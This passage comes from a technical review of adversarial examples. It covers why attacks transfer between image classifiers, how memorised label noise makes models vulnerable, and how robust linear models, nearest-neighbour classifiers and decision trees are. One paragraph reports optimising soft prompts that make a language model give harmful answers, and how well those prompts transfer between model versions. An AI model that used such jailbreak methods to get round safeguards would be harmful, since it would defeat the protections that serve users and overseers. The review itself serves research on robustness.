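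Liu and colleagues attacked several networks together, which favoured evidence that all of them use. Nakkiran used extra networks for the opposite purpose, to keep shared evidence out of the perturbation. Both methods worked, so the attacker's objective determines whether an attack exploits shared weaknesses or ones specific to a single network.

Attacks that aim for a chosen label transfer much better on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, more than half of Nakkiran's ordinary PGD attacks made a new network give the attacker's label. But his networks all had the same design and only ten labels to choose from. ImageNet has a thousand labels, and Liu and colleagues picked targets far in meaning from the true label.

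Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing its model or training data. Of the targeted images computed on VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels unrelated to their true content, and 2% received labels close to the attacker's target. For targeted images computed on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. The researchers judged by eye which labels were related.

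### Gradients can differ while weaknesses overlap

Goodfellow and colleagues expected attacks to transfer because models trained on the same task learn similar functions. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) summarises their account, in which the direction of a perturbation matters more than its exact position, and a direction that works against one model also works against others.

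Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned this idea into a formula. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model of their own, and uses it against a target model. If the target's loss is roughly linear over an ℓ2 budget ε, the attack raises it by

increase in the target's loss = ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₂ · cos θ

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and θ is the angle between this gradient and the surrogate's. An attack computed directly on the target has θ = 0, so cos θ is the share of the direct attack's damage that transfers.

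Demontis and colleagues trained six kinds of model, from linear classifiers to small neural networks and random forests, to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They made a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each. They trained the target models on 5,900 digits and the surrogates, on which they computed the attacks to be transferred, on 5,900 different ones. When two models had more similar gradients, the perturbations computed on them were also more similar, and a transferred attack did a larger share of the damage that a direct attack did.

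Because the training sets did not overlap, the transfer could not depend on mislabelled images that both models had memorised. Memorised labels may still make a network more vulnerable.

Strongly regularised surrogates also produced attacks that transferred better, even when trained on only a fifth of the data. When Demontis and colleagues retrained a weakly regularised model on a new sample, its loss changed more, so an attack on it could end at a peak in the loss that other models lack. This fits Tanay and Griffin's view that weak regularisation lets a model fit accidental features of its training sample.

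The ImageNet results seem to conflict with the formula. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were almost perpendicular to one another, yet untargeted attacks transferred well between the networks. They concluded that Goodfellow's explanation, tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10, does not hold for large networks trained on ImageNet.

They also took a plane through a photograph of an anemone fish, containing VGG-16's gradient and a random direction, and drew the region where each network classified the image correctly. The edges of these regions nearly coincided across the five networks. Along VGG-16's gradient, all three ResNets first misclassified the image as "orange". VGG-16 also had a small hole inside its correct region that the other networks lacked, so an attack that ended there would fool VGG-16 alone. This is only one photograph, but it shows that VGG-16 has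 both a weakness it shares with the other networks and one of its own.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) suggest how attacks can transfer between models whose gradients are nearly perpendicular. They counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations fool a model on the same input. Suppose a fraction α of the loss increase from a gradient step is enough to change the model's answer. The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of those directions can each raise the loss that much with a step of the same size.

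"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" tested two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with an ℓ2 budget of 5. It found an average of 44.28 orthogonal directions that fooled the source network, and 24.87 of them also fooled the other. With 44 such directions, each has a cosine of about 1/√44, or 0.15, with the source network's gradient, which is an angle of about 81 degrees. A perturbation can therefore be nearly perpendicular to a network's gradient and still fool it, if the budget is large enough. Random perturbations drawn from the space spanned by these directions fooled the source network 99% of the time and the other network 89% of the time.

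Convolutional networks shared fewer adversarial directions. Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 15.18 directions that fooled the source network, of which 2.24 transferred to the target. Random mixtures of directions fooled the source 80% of the time and the target 63% of the time.

An ℓ2 budget of 5 is large for MNIST. Moving a digit straight towards the nearest digit of another class changed a logistic regression's prediction after a distance of about 4, so some of the perturbations may have altered which digit people would see. The shared region is probably smaller at budgets that are certain to preserve the true label.

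Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. For most pairs of models, this gap was smaller than the distance from a digit to either boundary, even in random directions. An early form of adversarial training did little to change this. The gap in the adversarial direction rose from 0.32 to 0.63, but the distance to the undefended network's boundary was 1.64, so a perturbation of about 2.3 would typically cross both boundaries.

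### Attacks computed without a model

The strongest evidence that transfer can come from the data is a perturbation that Tramèr and colleagues computed without any model. They averaged the images of 3s and of 7s separately, then shifted each test image by an ℓ2 distance of 4 towards the other digit's average.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
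| Quadratic (uses products of pairs of pixels) | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Some shifted images showed a faint ghost of the other digit, but their correct labels remained obvious. The same method worked on models that classified Android apps as malware or legitimate software. Changing fewer than 10 of the 1,000 yes-or-no features lowered a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%.

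The difference between class averages is a non-robust feature by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, because it predicts the label but a change within the budget can reverse it. Linear models also tend to rely on this direction. For this perturbation, non-robust features and local linearity describe the same failure. The pattern comes from the data, and linear behaviour explains why so many models respond to it in proportion to its size.

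Tramèr and colleagues also built a task in which attacks do not transfer. They altered two central pixels in every digit so that they had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. This relation predicts the label perfectly, but a linear model cannot use it, while a quadratic model can. Before the change, more than 60% of single-step attacks transferred between the two models. Afterwards, both models were still easy to attack, but ordinary attacks on the linear model no longer fooled the quadratic one. Flipping the sign of the two pixels fooled only the quadratic model.

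The artefact is a genuine pattern in the data, yet the attack on it did not transfer. So a perturbation may fail to transfer between models of different designs because one model cannot learn the pattern it exploits, rather than because that pattern is an accident of training. Crawford and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by comparing each network with others of the same design.

Transfer can also occur between models that fail for different reasons. In the experiment with 8s and 9s, attacks computed on other models fooled random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradient to align with those of the other models. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that tested whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An ℓ2 attack changes nearly every pixel, so it is likely to cross such a threshold somewhere in each tree. Forests were much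 more robust on the Android data, where the attacker could change only a few features.

### Do attacks transfer best to networks that can learn from them?

Ilyas and colleagues looked for a direct link between transfer and non-robust features. They trained five network designs on the images from their shifted-label experiment, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. They also measured how often attacks on that ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of each design. The designs that learned more from the perturbed images, as measured by accuracy on ordinary test images, were also fooled more often by the attacks.

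The non-robust features explanation predicts this, but five designs are a small sample, and both measurements may depend on a third factor. For example, a design that resembles a ResNet-50 may learn more easily from that network's perturbations and also have similar gradients.

Nakkiran instead changed the attack and kept the network design fixed. In a reply published with his article, Ilyas and colleagues added his non-transferring attack to their plot and reported that the new point fell neatly on the trend line. They took this as further evidence that attacks transfer when they contain features that generalise.

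His attack may also add evidence for the true class, which would lower both measurements, so his data point confirms the explanation less strongly than one from a perturbation that merely left out shared evidence. Even so, the plot tests the explanation in a way that a high transfer rate alone does not, because an attack that transferred widely but from which new networks learned nothing would have fallen far from the line.

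### The same function with different internals

Similar internal representations might explain transfer without reference to the data. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* by comparing attacks on a network's input with attacks on its internal representations. They began from the findings that attacks on images transfer between classifiers, but that two groups had failed to transfer such attacks between models that process images and text together.

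They first considered two networks that give identical outputs for every input. One computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of x and w is a list of weights. The other applies the same rotation to both φ(x) and w, so the rotations cancel. Any change to x therefore has the same effect on both outputs.

By contrast, a perturbation added directly to the internal representation does not reliably transfer. The best perturbation against the original network points along its weight vector w, but the other network's weights point in a different direction. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the perturbation is as likely to help the other network as to harm it, and the share of the damage that transfers averages zero. Its typical size is about √(2/(πH)), or 3.5% when H = 512.

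Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. They searched for one perturbation that would push 20 images of one class towards a chosen label, and applied it either to the pixels or to one of the network's layers. Pixel attacks were about as successful on new networks as on the networks they were computed on, or slightly less so. Layer attacks worked on their own networks but rarely on new ones. Attacks on the first layer transferred best, perhaps because the networks differ least there. Attacking up to seven networks at once did not help the layer attacks, whereas attacking several at once had helped the pixel attacks of Liu and colleagues.

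This experiment used ℓ∞ bounds from 0.25 to 1.0, much larger than the usual 8/255, so it does not establish how attacks with small pixel changes would transfer. But it does show that ordinary transfer does not require networks to arrange their internal representations alike. Each network's layers turn the same pixel change into a harmful internal change in that network's own coordinates.

Internal attacks also transferred when the models' representations were similar. Gupta and colleagues made 13 versions of one language model by briefly retraining it on different text collections. They then optimised a soft prompt, a sequence of 80 internal vectors placed before a request, to make the model produce harmful answers. Soft prompts transferred consistently between the 13 versions, whose internal vectors had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, but generally not between independently developed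 models, where the average was below 0.05. The 13 versions also started from the same weights and behave alike in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate similar representations as the cause.

A rotation preserves the angles between internal directions, so any overlap between concepts remains. Superposition could therefore still explain why the same pixels affect both networks.

### Do attacks transfer to people?

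Adversarial perturbations can influence people, who share neither weights nor training images with an image classifier. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used methods that transfer attacks from known models to unknown ones, and matched the models' early processing to that of human vision. Perturbations that transferred strongly between vision models also influenced how people with limited time classified the images. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported that people are also influenced by subtle perturbations they might well dismiss as harmless image artefacts.

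If these effects are real, some perturbations contain evidence that does not depend on any network's weights or design. But Elsayed and colleagues used perturbations that transferred strongly between models, so their result does not apply to every PGD attack. A shift in people's choices is also a much weaker effect than a network's near-total failure under direct attack.

Other studies reach different conclusions about how far people and networks interpret adversarial images alike. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people reliably predicted the labels machines gave to many kinds of image, including television static, handwritten digits and photographs of 3D objects. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* describes five experiments in which agreement depended on the choice of images, the answer options, the attack algorithm and the network's training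 data. When the researchers controlled for these factors, agreement fell to near chance. Even when several networks confidently gave an image the same label, people seldom agreed with it.

These two papers test whether people can tell what a machine will call an image, so they do not directly contradict the finding that a small perturbation can shift people's choices. They do suggest another reason for the shift, which is that people choosing from a few labels may make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Such guesses would be compatible with the non-robust features explanation if the colour is correlated with the class, as blue is with planes.

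### Shared faults and shared features

Adversarial examples often transfer between models, so they cannot all be accidents of one trained network. This does not show that the ones that transfer all exploit useful patterns, because networks may share a fault. Suppose some feature of convolutional design made every such network respond strongly to a fine grid that never appears in photographs. Attacks that added the grid would transfer between convolutional networks because of their design, not the data. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) notes that pixel attacks transfer poorly from convolutional networks to transformers. A fault specific to convolutional networks would explain this as well as a difference in the patterns the two designs learn.

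Training a new network on the perturbed images can help show whether an attack transfers because of patterns in the data or because the networks share a design. If the attack adds a grid that is absent from real photographs, the grid can't help the new network classify them, however well the attack transfers. Ilyas and colleagues used perturbations from an ordinary attack, and Nakkiran designed his not to transfer. A more demanding test would do the reverse and search for perturbations that fool many networks but don't help a new one classify ordinary images. If researchers found many of them within the usual limits on perturbation size, the networks' shared design would account for part of the transfer now attributed to the data.

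## Does memorising wrong labels make models vulnerable?

A network that fits every training label gives the wrong answer in some region around each mislabelled example, and an attacker can alter ordinary images so that they fall in those regions. The harm depends on how far each region extends and how many ordinary images are close enough for the attacker to move into one.

### Black images and white images

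Nakkiran's task of telling black images from white ones isolates the effect. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, and its values are all −1 (black) or all +1 (white), plus random noise of up to 0.1. A tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can identify the colour even if an attacker changes every value by up to 0.9, so the data contain no useful pattern that a small change could reverse.

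Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then flipped its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass over the data, the network was robust. The failure requires both kinds of noise. Without wrong labels there is nothing to memorise, and without pixel noise a mislabelled white image would be identical to a correctly labelled one, so no network could fit both.

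The attack is far too small to turn a test image into one of the memorised images. Because each white image has independent noise, even the nearest of the roughly 500 mislabelled ones typically differs from a white test image by about 0.19 in at least one of its 3,072 values (the ℓ∞ distance), roughly 19 times the size of the attack. Fitting the wrong labels therefore made the network fragile well beyond the images it memorised. Nakkiran's explanation is that a network's output has to change very sharply with its input to give different answers to nearly identical images.

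### Adding wrong labels to MNIST

In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues varied label noise and pixel noise separately. They made 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to either a single MNIST picture of a 0 or a single picture of a 1. They flipped a share of the labels, trained a four-layer network, and attacked it with 400 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 64/255.

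With little pixel noise, the network could not distinguish the mislabelled images from the rest, so it failed to fit them, and its error under attack stayed low. This case serves as a control because the data contained wrong labels that the network had not memorised. With more pixel noise, the network fitted every label, and its error under attack rose with the share of wrong labels. When the pixel noise had a variance of 1, error under attack jumped over a range of label noise in which ordinary test error stayed near zero.

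Sanyal and colleagues found a similar result on the full MNIST set. As they gave random labels to a larger share of the training set, a convolutional network's error under adversarial attack rose steeply, while its ordinary test error rose much more slowly.

If memorised labels are the cause, attacks should also move images towards the mislabelled ones. To check this in the two-picture task, Sanyal and colleagues projected the network's last internal layer onto two dimensions. After 20 training steps the network separated the correctly labelled images well, and few attacks succeeded. After 160 steps it had fitted the wrong labels too, and most of the 0s that the attack had turned into "1" lay close to the training 0s labelled "1". These attacked images had to lie on the "1" side of the layer's boundary, but they could have landed among the real 1s instead.

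Adversarial training seems to reduce this memorisation. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images. An ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one got 997 training images wrong, 994 of which had random labels. If all ten classes were equally likely, about 8,100 of the 9,000 random labels would be wrong, so the adversarially trained network seems to have fitted about seven in eight of the wrong labels. Their conclusion that adversarial training ignores noisy labels therefore seems to overstate the effect.

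Adversarial training also tends not to fit unusual but correctly labelled images, which reduces accuracy on similar test images. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, it lowered training accuracy from 99.98% to 86.03% and test accuracy from 95.25% to 81.62%.

### A theorem about every model that fits the noise

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, proved that memorised noise makes any model vulnerable if there is enough data. Suppose that each training label in a two-class problem is wrong with probability η and that the attacker's budget is ρ. Let N be the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that together cover all the inputs the data can contain. If a model fits all m training examples, and

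m ≥ (8N/η) · log(2N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its robust error is at least 1/4.

Balls that each hold less than 1/(2N) of the data together hold less than half of it, so the remaining balls cover at least half. In each remaining ball, one class makes up at least half of the data. With m this large, every one of these balls almost certainly contains a mislabelled training example from its larger class. Two points in a ball of radius ρ/2 are at most ρ apart, so an attacker can move any other member of that class in the ball onto the mislabelled example. At least a quarter of the data is therefore vulnerable. The argument applies even to a classifier that is wrong only at the exact positions of the mislabelled examples.

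The condition is hard to meet. With 50,000 training examples, a tenth of them mislabelled, and δ = 0.05, the theorem applies only if 77 or fewer balls can cover the data, because the formula requires about 49,500 examples for 77 balls and more than 50,000 for 78. Every possible photograph would have to fall into one of 77 groups whose members differ from one another by no more than the attack budget.

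Paleka and Sanyal acknowledge that the theorem cannot explain the experiments. They estimate that for MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the theorem would require more than 10^784 training images, although label noise has a clear effect with 50,000. Their estimate is rough, since 5^784 (about 10^548) cubes of side 0.2 cover the whole space of 784-pixel images, but no dataset could contain either number of images.

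Natural images fill only a small part of that space, but the bound still doesn't explain the experimental results when this is taken into account. If the data had k dimensions, N would grow like (1/ρ)^k, and quadrupling the budget would produce the same error with 4^k times less label noise. In a CIFAR-10 experiment that Paleka and Sanyal reuse, a network reached 80% error with 70% label noise at a budget of 0.001, and with 10% label noise at 0.004. That gives 4^k = 7, so k would be about 1.4, far too few dimensions for photographs.

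A better proof could not lower the number of examples required for all models and data. Paleka and Sanyal describe a task on a sphere in d dimensions in which a classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy examples (about 2 × 10^13 when d is 3,072) while its robust error shrinks to zero as d grows. The training points lie so far apart that hardly any test point comes near one.

The theorem doesn't account for how a network behaves between its training points. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data that lie on a line in a plane. One model fits each mislabelled point with a tiny interval on the line. Another fits each with a T-shaped region, which is narrow where it crosses the line and wide just above it. Both fit the same labels, but in the second model an attacker can push every point beneath the wide bar upwards into the wrong class. Paleka and Sanyal don't claim that networks learn T-shaped regions,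 though Nakkiran's network also failed far from the images it had memorised. They conjecture that networks with one hidden layer become vulnerable at much smaller sample sizes than the theorem requires.

### Human mistakes do less harm than random ones

The MNIST experiments assigned wrong labels at random, which is close to the worst case. Paleka and Sanyal compared random label noise with a poisoner who chooses which examples to mislabel. With twice the attack budget and a training set larger by a logarithmic factor, random noise is guaranteed to cause at least half the robust error that the poisoner can.

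Human labelling mistakes are less evenly spread than random ones. Wei and colleagues had three people label each image in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the majority vote was wrong for about 9% of CIFAR-10 images and 40% of CIFAR-100 images. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks on these labels, the original labels, or labels with the same rate of random errors. On both data sets, random errors reduced robustness more than human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

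Paleka and Sanyal suggest that people tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours for an attacker to exploit. They found that the CIFAR-10 images people had mislabelled were less typical than average. They judged how typical an image was by how much a network's performance on it depends on having trained on it.

This result limits how much of the ordinary vulnerability of CIFAR-10 networks could come from wrong labels. Human errors at a 9% rate added little to the error under attack. The error had room to rise, since random errors at the same rate did raise it. Errors in the standard labels are presumably much rarer, so they can account for only a small part of the vulnerability.

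### Can a model memorise noise and stay robust?

Large models often fit noisy labels exactly and still predict new data well, which researchers call benign overfitting. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies this effect under attack in linear regression, where an attacker with an ℓ2 budget α can shift the model's output by up to α times the length of its weight vector. Under the usual conditions for benign overfitting, as the data set grows, the ordinary error of the smallest-weight model that fits all the data tends to zero, but its error under attack tends to infinity.

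The model fits the label noise using many directions in which the data barely vary. Ordinary inputs have only small components in these directions, so the extra weight on them hardly affects predictions, but an attacker can push an input along all of them at once. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary fails in much the same way, and here label noise causes the tilt. Under somewhat stricter conditions, no choice of penalty strength on the weights makes the errors on ordinary and attacked inputs both small.

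*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) extended the negative result from one linear model to every regression method that fits noisy data closely. Under attack, these methods have extra error that depends on the largest noise among the training points within the attacker's reach. More data puts more noisy points within reach, so a larger training set can make the model less robust. In one simulation with a single input variable and an attack of size 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 points reduced the error of a method that does not fit the noise from 0.191 to 0.121, but raised the error of a method that fits every point exactly from 1.233 to 2.246. If vulnerability came from too little data, the second error should have fallen too, so whether more data helps may depend on whether the model fits the noise.

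Peng and Yang's theory has the same weakness in high dimensions as the theorem about balls. For n examples with d input values, the error stops shrinking with more data once the attack size exceeds roughly n^(−1/d). For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, this threshold is about 0.996, nearly the full range of a pixel. Peng and Yang note that high dimension can reduce the damage, because the data points have more room to spread out.

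In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit every wrong label in its training data and still come close to the lowest possible error, with or without an attack. The proof requires few wrong labels, moderate perturbations and more input dimensions than the square of the number of training examples. With so many dimensions, the random parts of any two inputs are almost perpendicular, so the classifier can fit a wrong label through that example's own noise and barely affect the others. The result is a counterexample to the claim that memorising wrong labels always makes models vulnerable, but it offers little reassurance about image classifiers, because 50,000 examples would require more than 2.5 billion dimensions.

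### Overfitting when every label is right

A model can also lose robustness by fitting labels that are all correct. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, proved this for linear regression. Write a for the model's error along the true weight direction and b for the length of its weights at right angles to it. If the attacker may only make changes that leave the true answer the same, the average squared error under an ℓ2 attack of size ε is

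a² + (1 + ε²)b² + √( (8ε²/π) · b²(a² + b²) )

Without an attack, the model's error is a² + b², so a and b matter equally, but an attack makes b add more to the error. With twice as many dimensions as examples, the smallest-weight model that fits the data exactly has a² = b² = 0.25, which gives an ordinary error of 0.5 and an error of about 0.77 under attack at ε = 0.4. A penalty on the weights reduces b faster than it increases a, so it lowers the error under attack, though the model no longer fits the data exactly and its ordinary error rises.

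Hao and Zhang seem to contradict this when they say that a linear model that fits noiseless data exactly is always robust. They mean that its weight vector is never longer than the true one, which bounds its error under attack. Donhauser and colleagues show that this error is still higher than it needs to be.

Donhauser and colleagues also found cases in adversarially trained linear classifiers where flipping a moderate share of the training labels lowered the error under attack. Enough wrong labels helped by preventing the model from fitting the training data exactly, which had made it less robust when the labels were clean. A well-chosen penalty on the weights worked better still.

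Neural networks overfit in a similar way during adversarial training, a pattern Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) call robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, they measured error on PGD-attacked test images throughout training. This error reached its minimum shortly after the first learning rate cut and then rose, while error on attacked training images kept falling.

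| Data | ℓ∞ budget | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Using the test set to choose when to stop training biases the lowest errors slightly downward. Still, with early stopping, plain PGD training matched TRADES, a newer method that had reported 43.4% error on CIFAR-10. Smoother learning-rate schedules and larger networks did not prevent the overfitting, and no other remedy on its own did better than early stopping.

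Rice and colleagues did not correct or corrupt any labels, so their results don't show how much of the overfitting comes from wrong labels. Work by Donhauser and colleagues suggests that some overfitting would remain even if every label were correct. They also trained small networks to tell 1s from 3s on a cleaned version of MNIST, and stopping early still improved robust accuracy.

### Sufficient, necessary or neither?

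Under some conditions, memorising wrong labels is enough to make a model vulnerable. In the black-and-white task, a network became vulnerable even though the data had no fragile pattern to exploit. Either stopping training early or removing the label noise prevents this. Merely having wrong labels in the training set is not enough, because a network may not fit them. Even fitting them does not always make it vulnerable, as the classifiers of Chen and colleagues show.

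Models can be vulnerable without memorising wrong labels. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks on concentric spheres with no mislabelled points, but the networks had adversarial examples. Even untrained networks, which have memorised nothing, can have them. Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network still failed on 43.2% of attacked test images at its best point in training, before most of the overfitting had taken place.

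Sanyal and colleagues likewise warn that removing noisy labels would not make networks robust, and they name the choice of internal representation as a second cause. They tested this second cause on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into broader groups. One network learned the broad groups directly. Another learned the 100 classes, and its scores were then added up within each group. The network that learned the 100 classes had lower error at every attack strength, although both had trained on the same images.

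## Are linear models, trees, convolutional networks and transformers vulnerable for the same reason?

Most of the networks in the experiments so far learned by gradient descent, responded almost linearly to small changes in their input and could fit nearly any set of labels. Other kinds of model lack one or more of these properties. If they are still vulnerable, the missing property is not necessary for vulnerability, though it may contribute in the networks that have it.

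### Linear models

A linear model picks a class by the sign of its score, w·x + b, and an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can move that score by at most

shift = ε · ‖w‖₁

Suppose a linear model takes 3,072 input values, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, and its weights have an ℓ2 length of 1. An ℓ∞ attacker can change each value by up to 8/255. If the weights are all equal, their absolute values add up to 55.4 and the attacker can move the score by 1.74. If all but one of the weights are zero, the attacker can move the score by only 0.03. An ℓ2 attacker can move the score equally far in both cases.

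Whether a shift of 1.74 changes the answer depends on how far the scores lie from the boundary. Tanay and Griffin describe a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. Its images are 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, learned nearly equal weights for the right half and almost none for the left. With these weights scaled to length 1, an attack of 8/255 moves the score by 2.2, more than the 1.74 above. But every image's score is about 35 from the boundary, so the attacker has to change pixels by up to 0.5, which turns the right half grey. People also see that image as halfway between the classes.

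Goodfellow and colleagues' argument suggests that linear models become more vulnerable as the number of inputs grows. Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, 51 times as many. A linear classifier had a 2.7% error rate at both sizes. The ℓ2 change needed to fool it on 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the typical change per pixel stayed at about 0.16. However, enlarging an image adds no new information, so the test does not cover inputs whose extra values each add weak new evidence.

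Fitting noise did make linear classifiers vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the black-and-white images with pure noise but kept their labels. With a suitable penalty on the weights, the classifier ignored most of the noise images, and attacks had to make large, visible changes to fool it. Without the penalty, the same type of model trained on the same data fitted every training image, and barely perceptible changes fooled it. The noise images have arbitrary labels, so this is a linear version of the harm that memorising such labels does to networks.

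The penalty does not fully solve the problem. Tanay and Griffin also rescaled the MNIST pixels to have equal variance, a routine step, and chose the penalty that gave the best accuracy. The classifier's error was only 1.2%, but its weight vector was about 86 degrees from the line between the average 3 and the average 7. Rescaling had magnified pixels that hardly vary, and the classifier relied on them.

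*Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) directly tests this kind of tilt. The experimenters took a linear classifier for 3s and 7s and added to its weights a growing multiple of a direction in which natural digits barely vary. Every version performed equally well on natural digits, but each was more vulnerable than the last. Only the tilt changed, so it caused the added vulnerability.

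Adversarial vulnerability does not require many input dimensions either. In *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021) fitted polynomials to just two training points on the line from 0 to 1, with 0 labelled "−" and 1 labelled "+". They used the same maximum-margin rule with two different sets of polynomial features. With Bernstein polynomials, the classifier of degree n is xⁿ − (1 − x)ⁿ, which changes sign only at 0.5. With Chebyshev polynomials, the classifier of degree 3 is 2u³ − u, where u = 2x − 1, and it changes sign at about 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85. It therefore labels 0.3 "+", although 0.3 is closer to the "−" example. At degree 31, the Chebyshev classifier's nearest sign change to each training point is only about 0.002 away.

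Barati and colleagues describe the general problem as a gap between typical and worst-case error. As the training set grows, the chance of an error can shrink quickly while the largest error shrinks slowly. They concede that this does not explain why attacks transfer between networks of different designs.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training set and gives a new input the majority label of the k closest examples. It has no weights to train and its answer changes in jumps, so neither gradient descent nor linearity can explain its failures.

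Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, proved that the robustness of a k-nearest-neighbour classifier depends on k and on how certain the labels are. Suppose that k = 3 and that inputs in some region belong to class 1 with probability 0.9 and to class 0 otherwise. The chance that the three training examples nearest a given spot all belong to class 0 is 0.001. Among 5,000 spots that share no neighbours, the chance that this happens at least once is over 99%. As the training set grows, an ever smaller region contains 5,000 such spots, so the distance from an input to a wrong answer shrinks to zero.

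If the best possible classifier has a 10% error rate in such a region, then as training data grows, a one-neighbour classifier's accuracy approaches 82% but its robustness disappears. The regression methods that fit noise exactly also became less robust with more data.

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier can be robust with a small k where the labels are certain. Where they are uncertain, Wang and colleagues guarantee robustness close to that of the best possible classifier if k grows like √(d·n·log n), with d input values and n examples. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, ignoring the constant, that means about 22,700 neighbours, nearly four times the roughly 6,000 images of each digit. Wang and colleagues call such a k too high to use, and they don't know whether a smaller one would be enough.

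They suggested a less demanding remedy. It deletes training examples that lie too close to examples with the opposite label, then classifies each input by its single nearest neighbour. On two data sets with two and seven input values, this classifier did better than the standard one at every attack size. On MNIST 1s and 7s, with 2,000 training images of 784 pixels each, it did slightly worse against small attacks and better against large ones. Removing the conflicting labels reduced vulnerability on the smaller problems, which supports the idea that the conflicts cause it.

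Some researchers have argued that nearest-neighbour classifiers resist the attacks that work on neural networks. According to *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to the way the region closest to each training example stretches out at right angles to the surface on which natural data lie. A step straight off that surface then leaves the nearest example unchanged, but would cross a tilted linear boundary.

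*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that nearest neighbours classified 78% of MNIST digits correctly at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, under perturbations that reduced an adversarially trained network to 0%. The 78% figure comes from attacks that exploit gradients, which nearest neighbours do not have. A budget of 0.5 is also enough to turn every digit into the same grey square, so no classifier can be robust there. The appearance of the perturbed images is more informative. Perturbations designed to fool nearest neighbours began to look like digits of the target class, unlike those designed to fool the adversarially trained network. Some of the nearest neighbours' errors may therefore be on images whose true label was starting to change.

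### Decision trees

A decision tree compares one input value at a time with a threshold and follows the matching branch to an answer. Gradient-boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. The model's output is constant between thresholds, so its gradient with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere, and an attacker can't use it to choose how to change the input.

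Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, attacked boosted trees with a search using only the model's predictions. They scaled every input value to lie between 0 and 1 and measured the average ℓ∞ size of the changes that fooled the model. They then changed the rule for choosing the trees' thresholds and retrained the trees.

| Data | Input values | Standard trees, accuracy | Standard trees, change needed | Robust trees, accuracy | Robust trees, change needed |
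|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 98.0% | 0.072 | 98.0% | 0.373 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 784 | 90.3% | 0.049 | 90.3% | 0.156 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 28 | 76.0% | 0.014 | 70.9% | 0.022 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 77.3% | 0.060 | 78.6% | 0.139 |
| cod-rna (gene sequences) | 8 | 96.5% | 0.053 | 88.0% | 0.062 |

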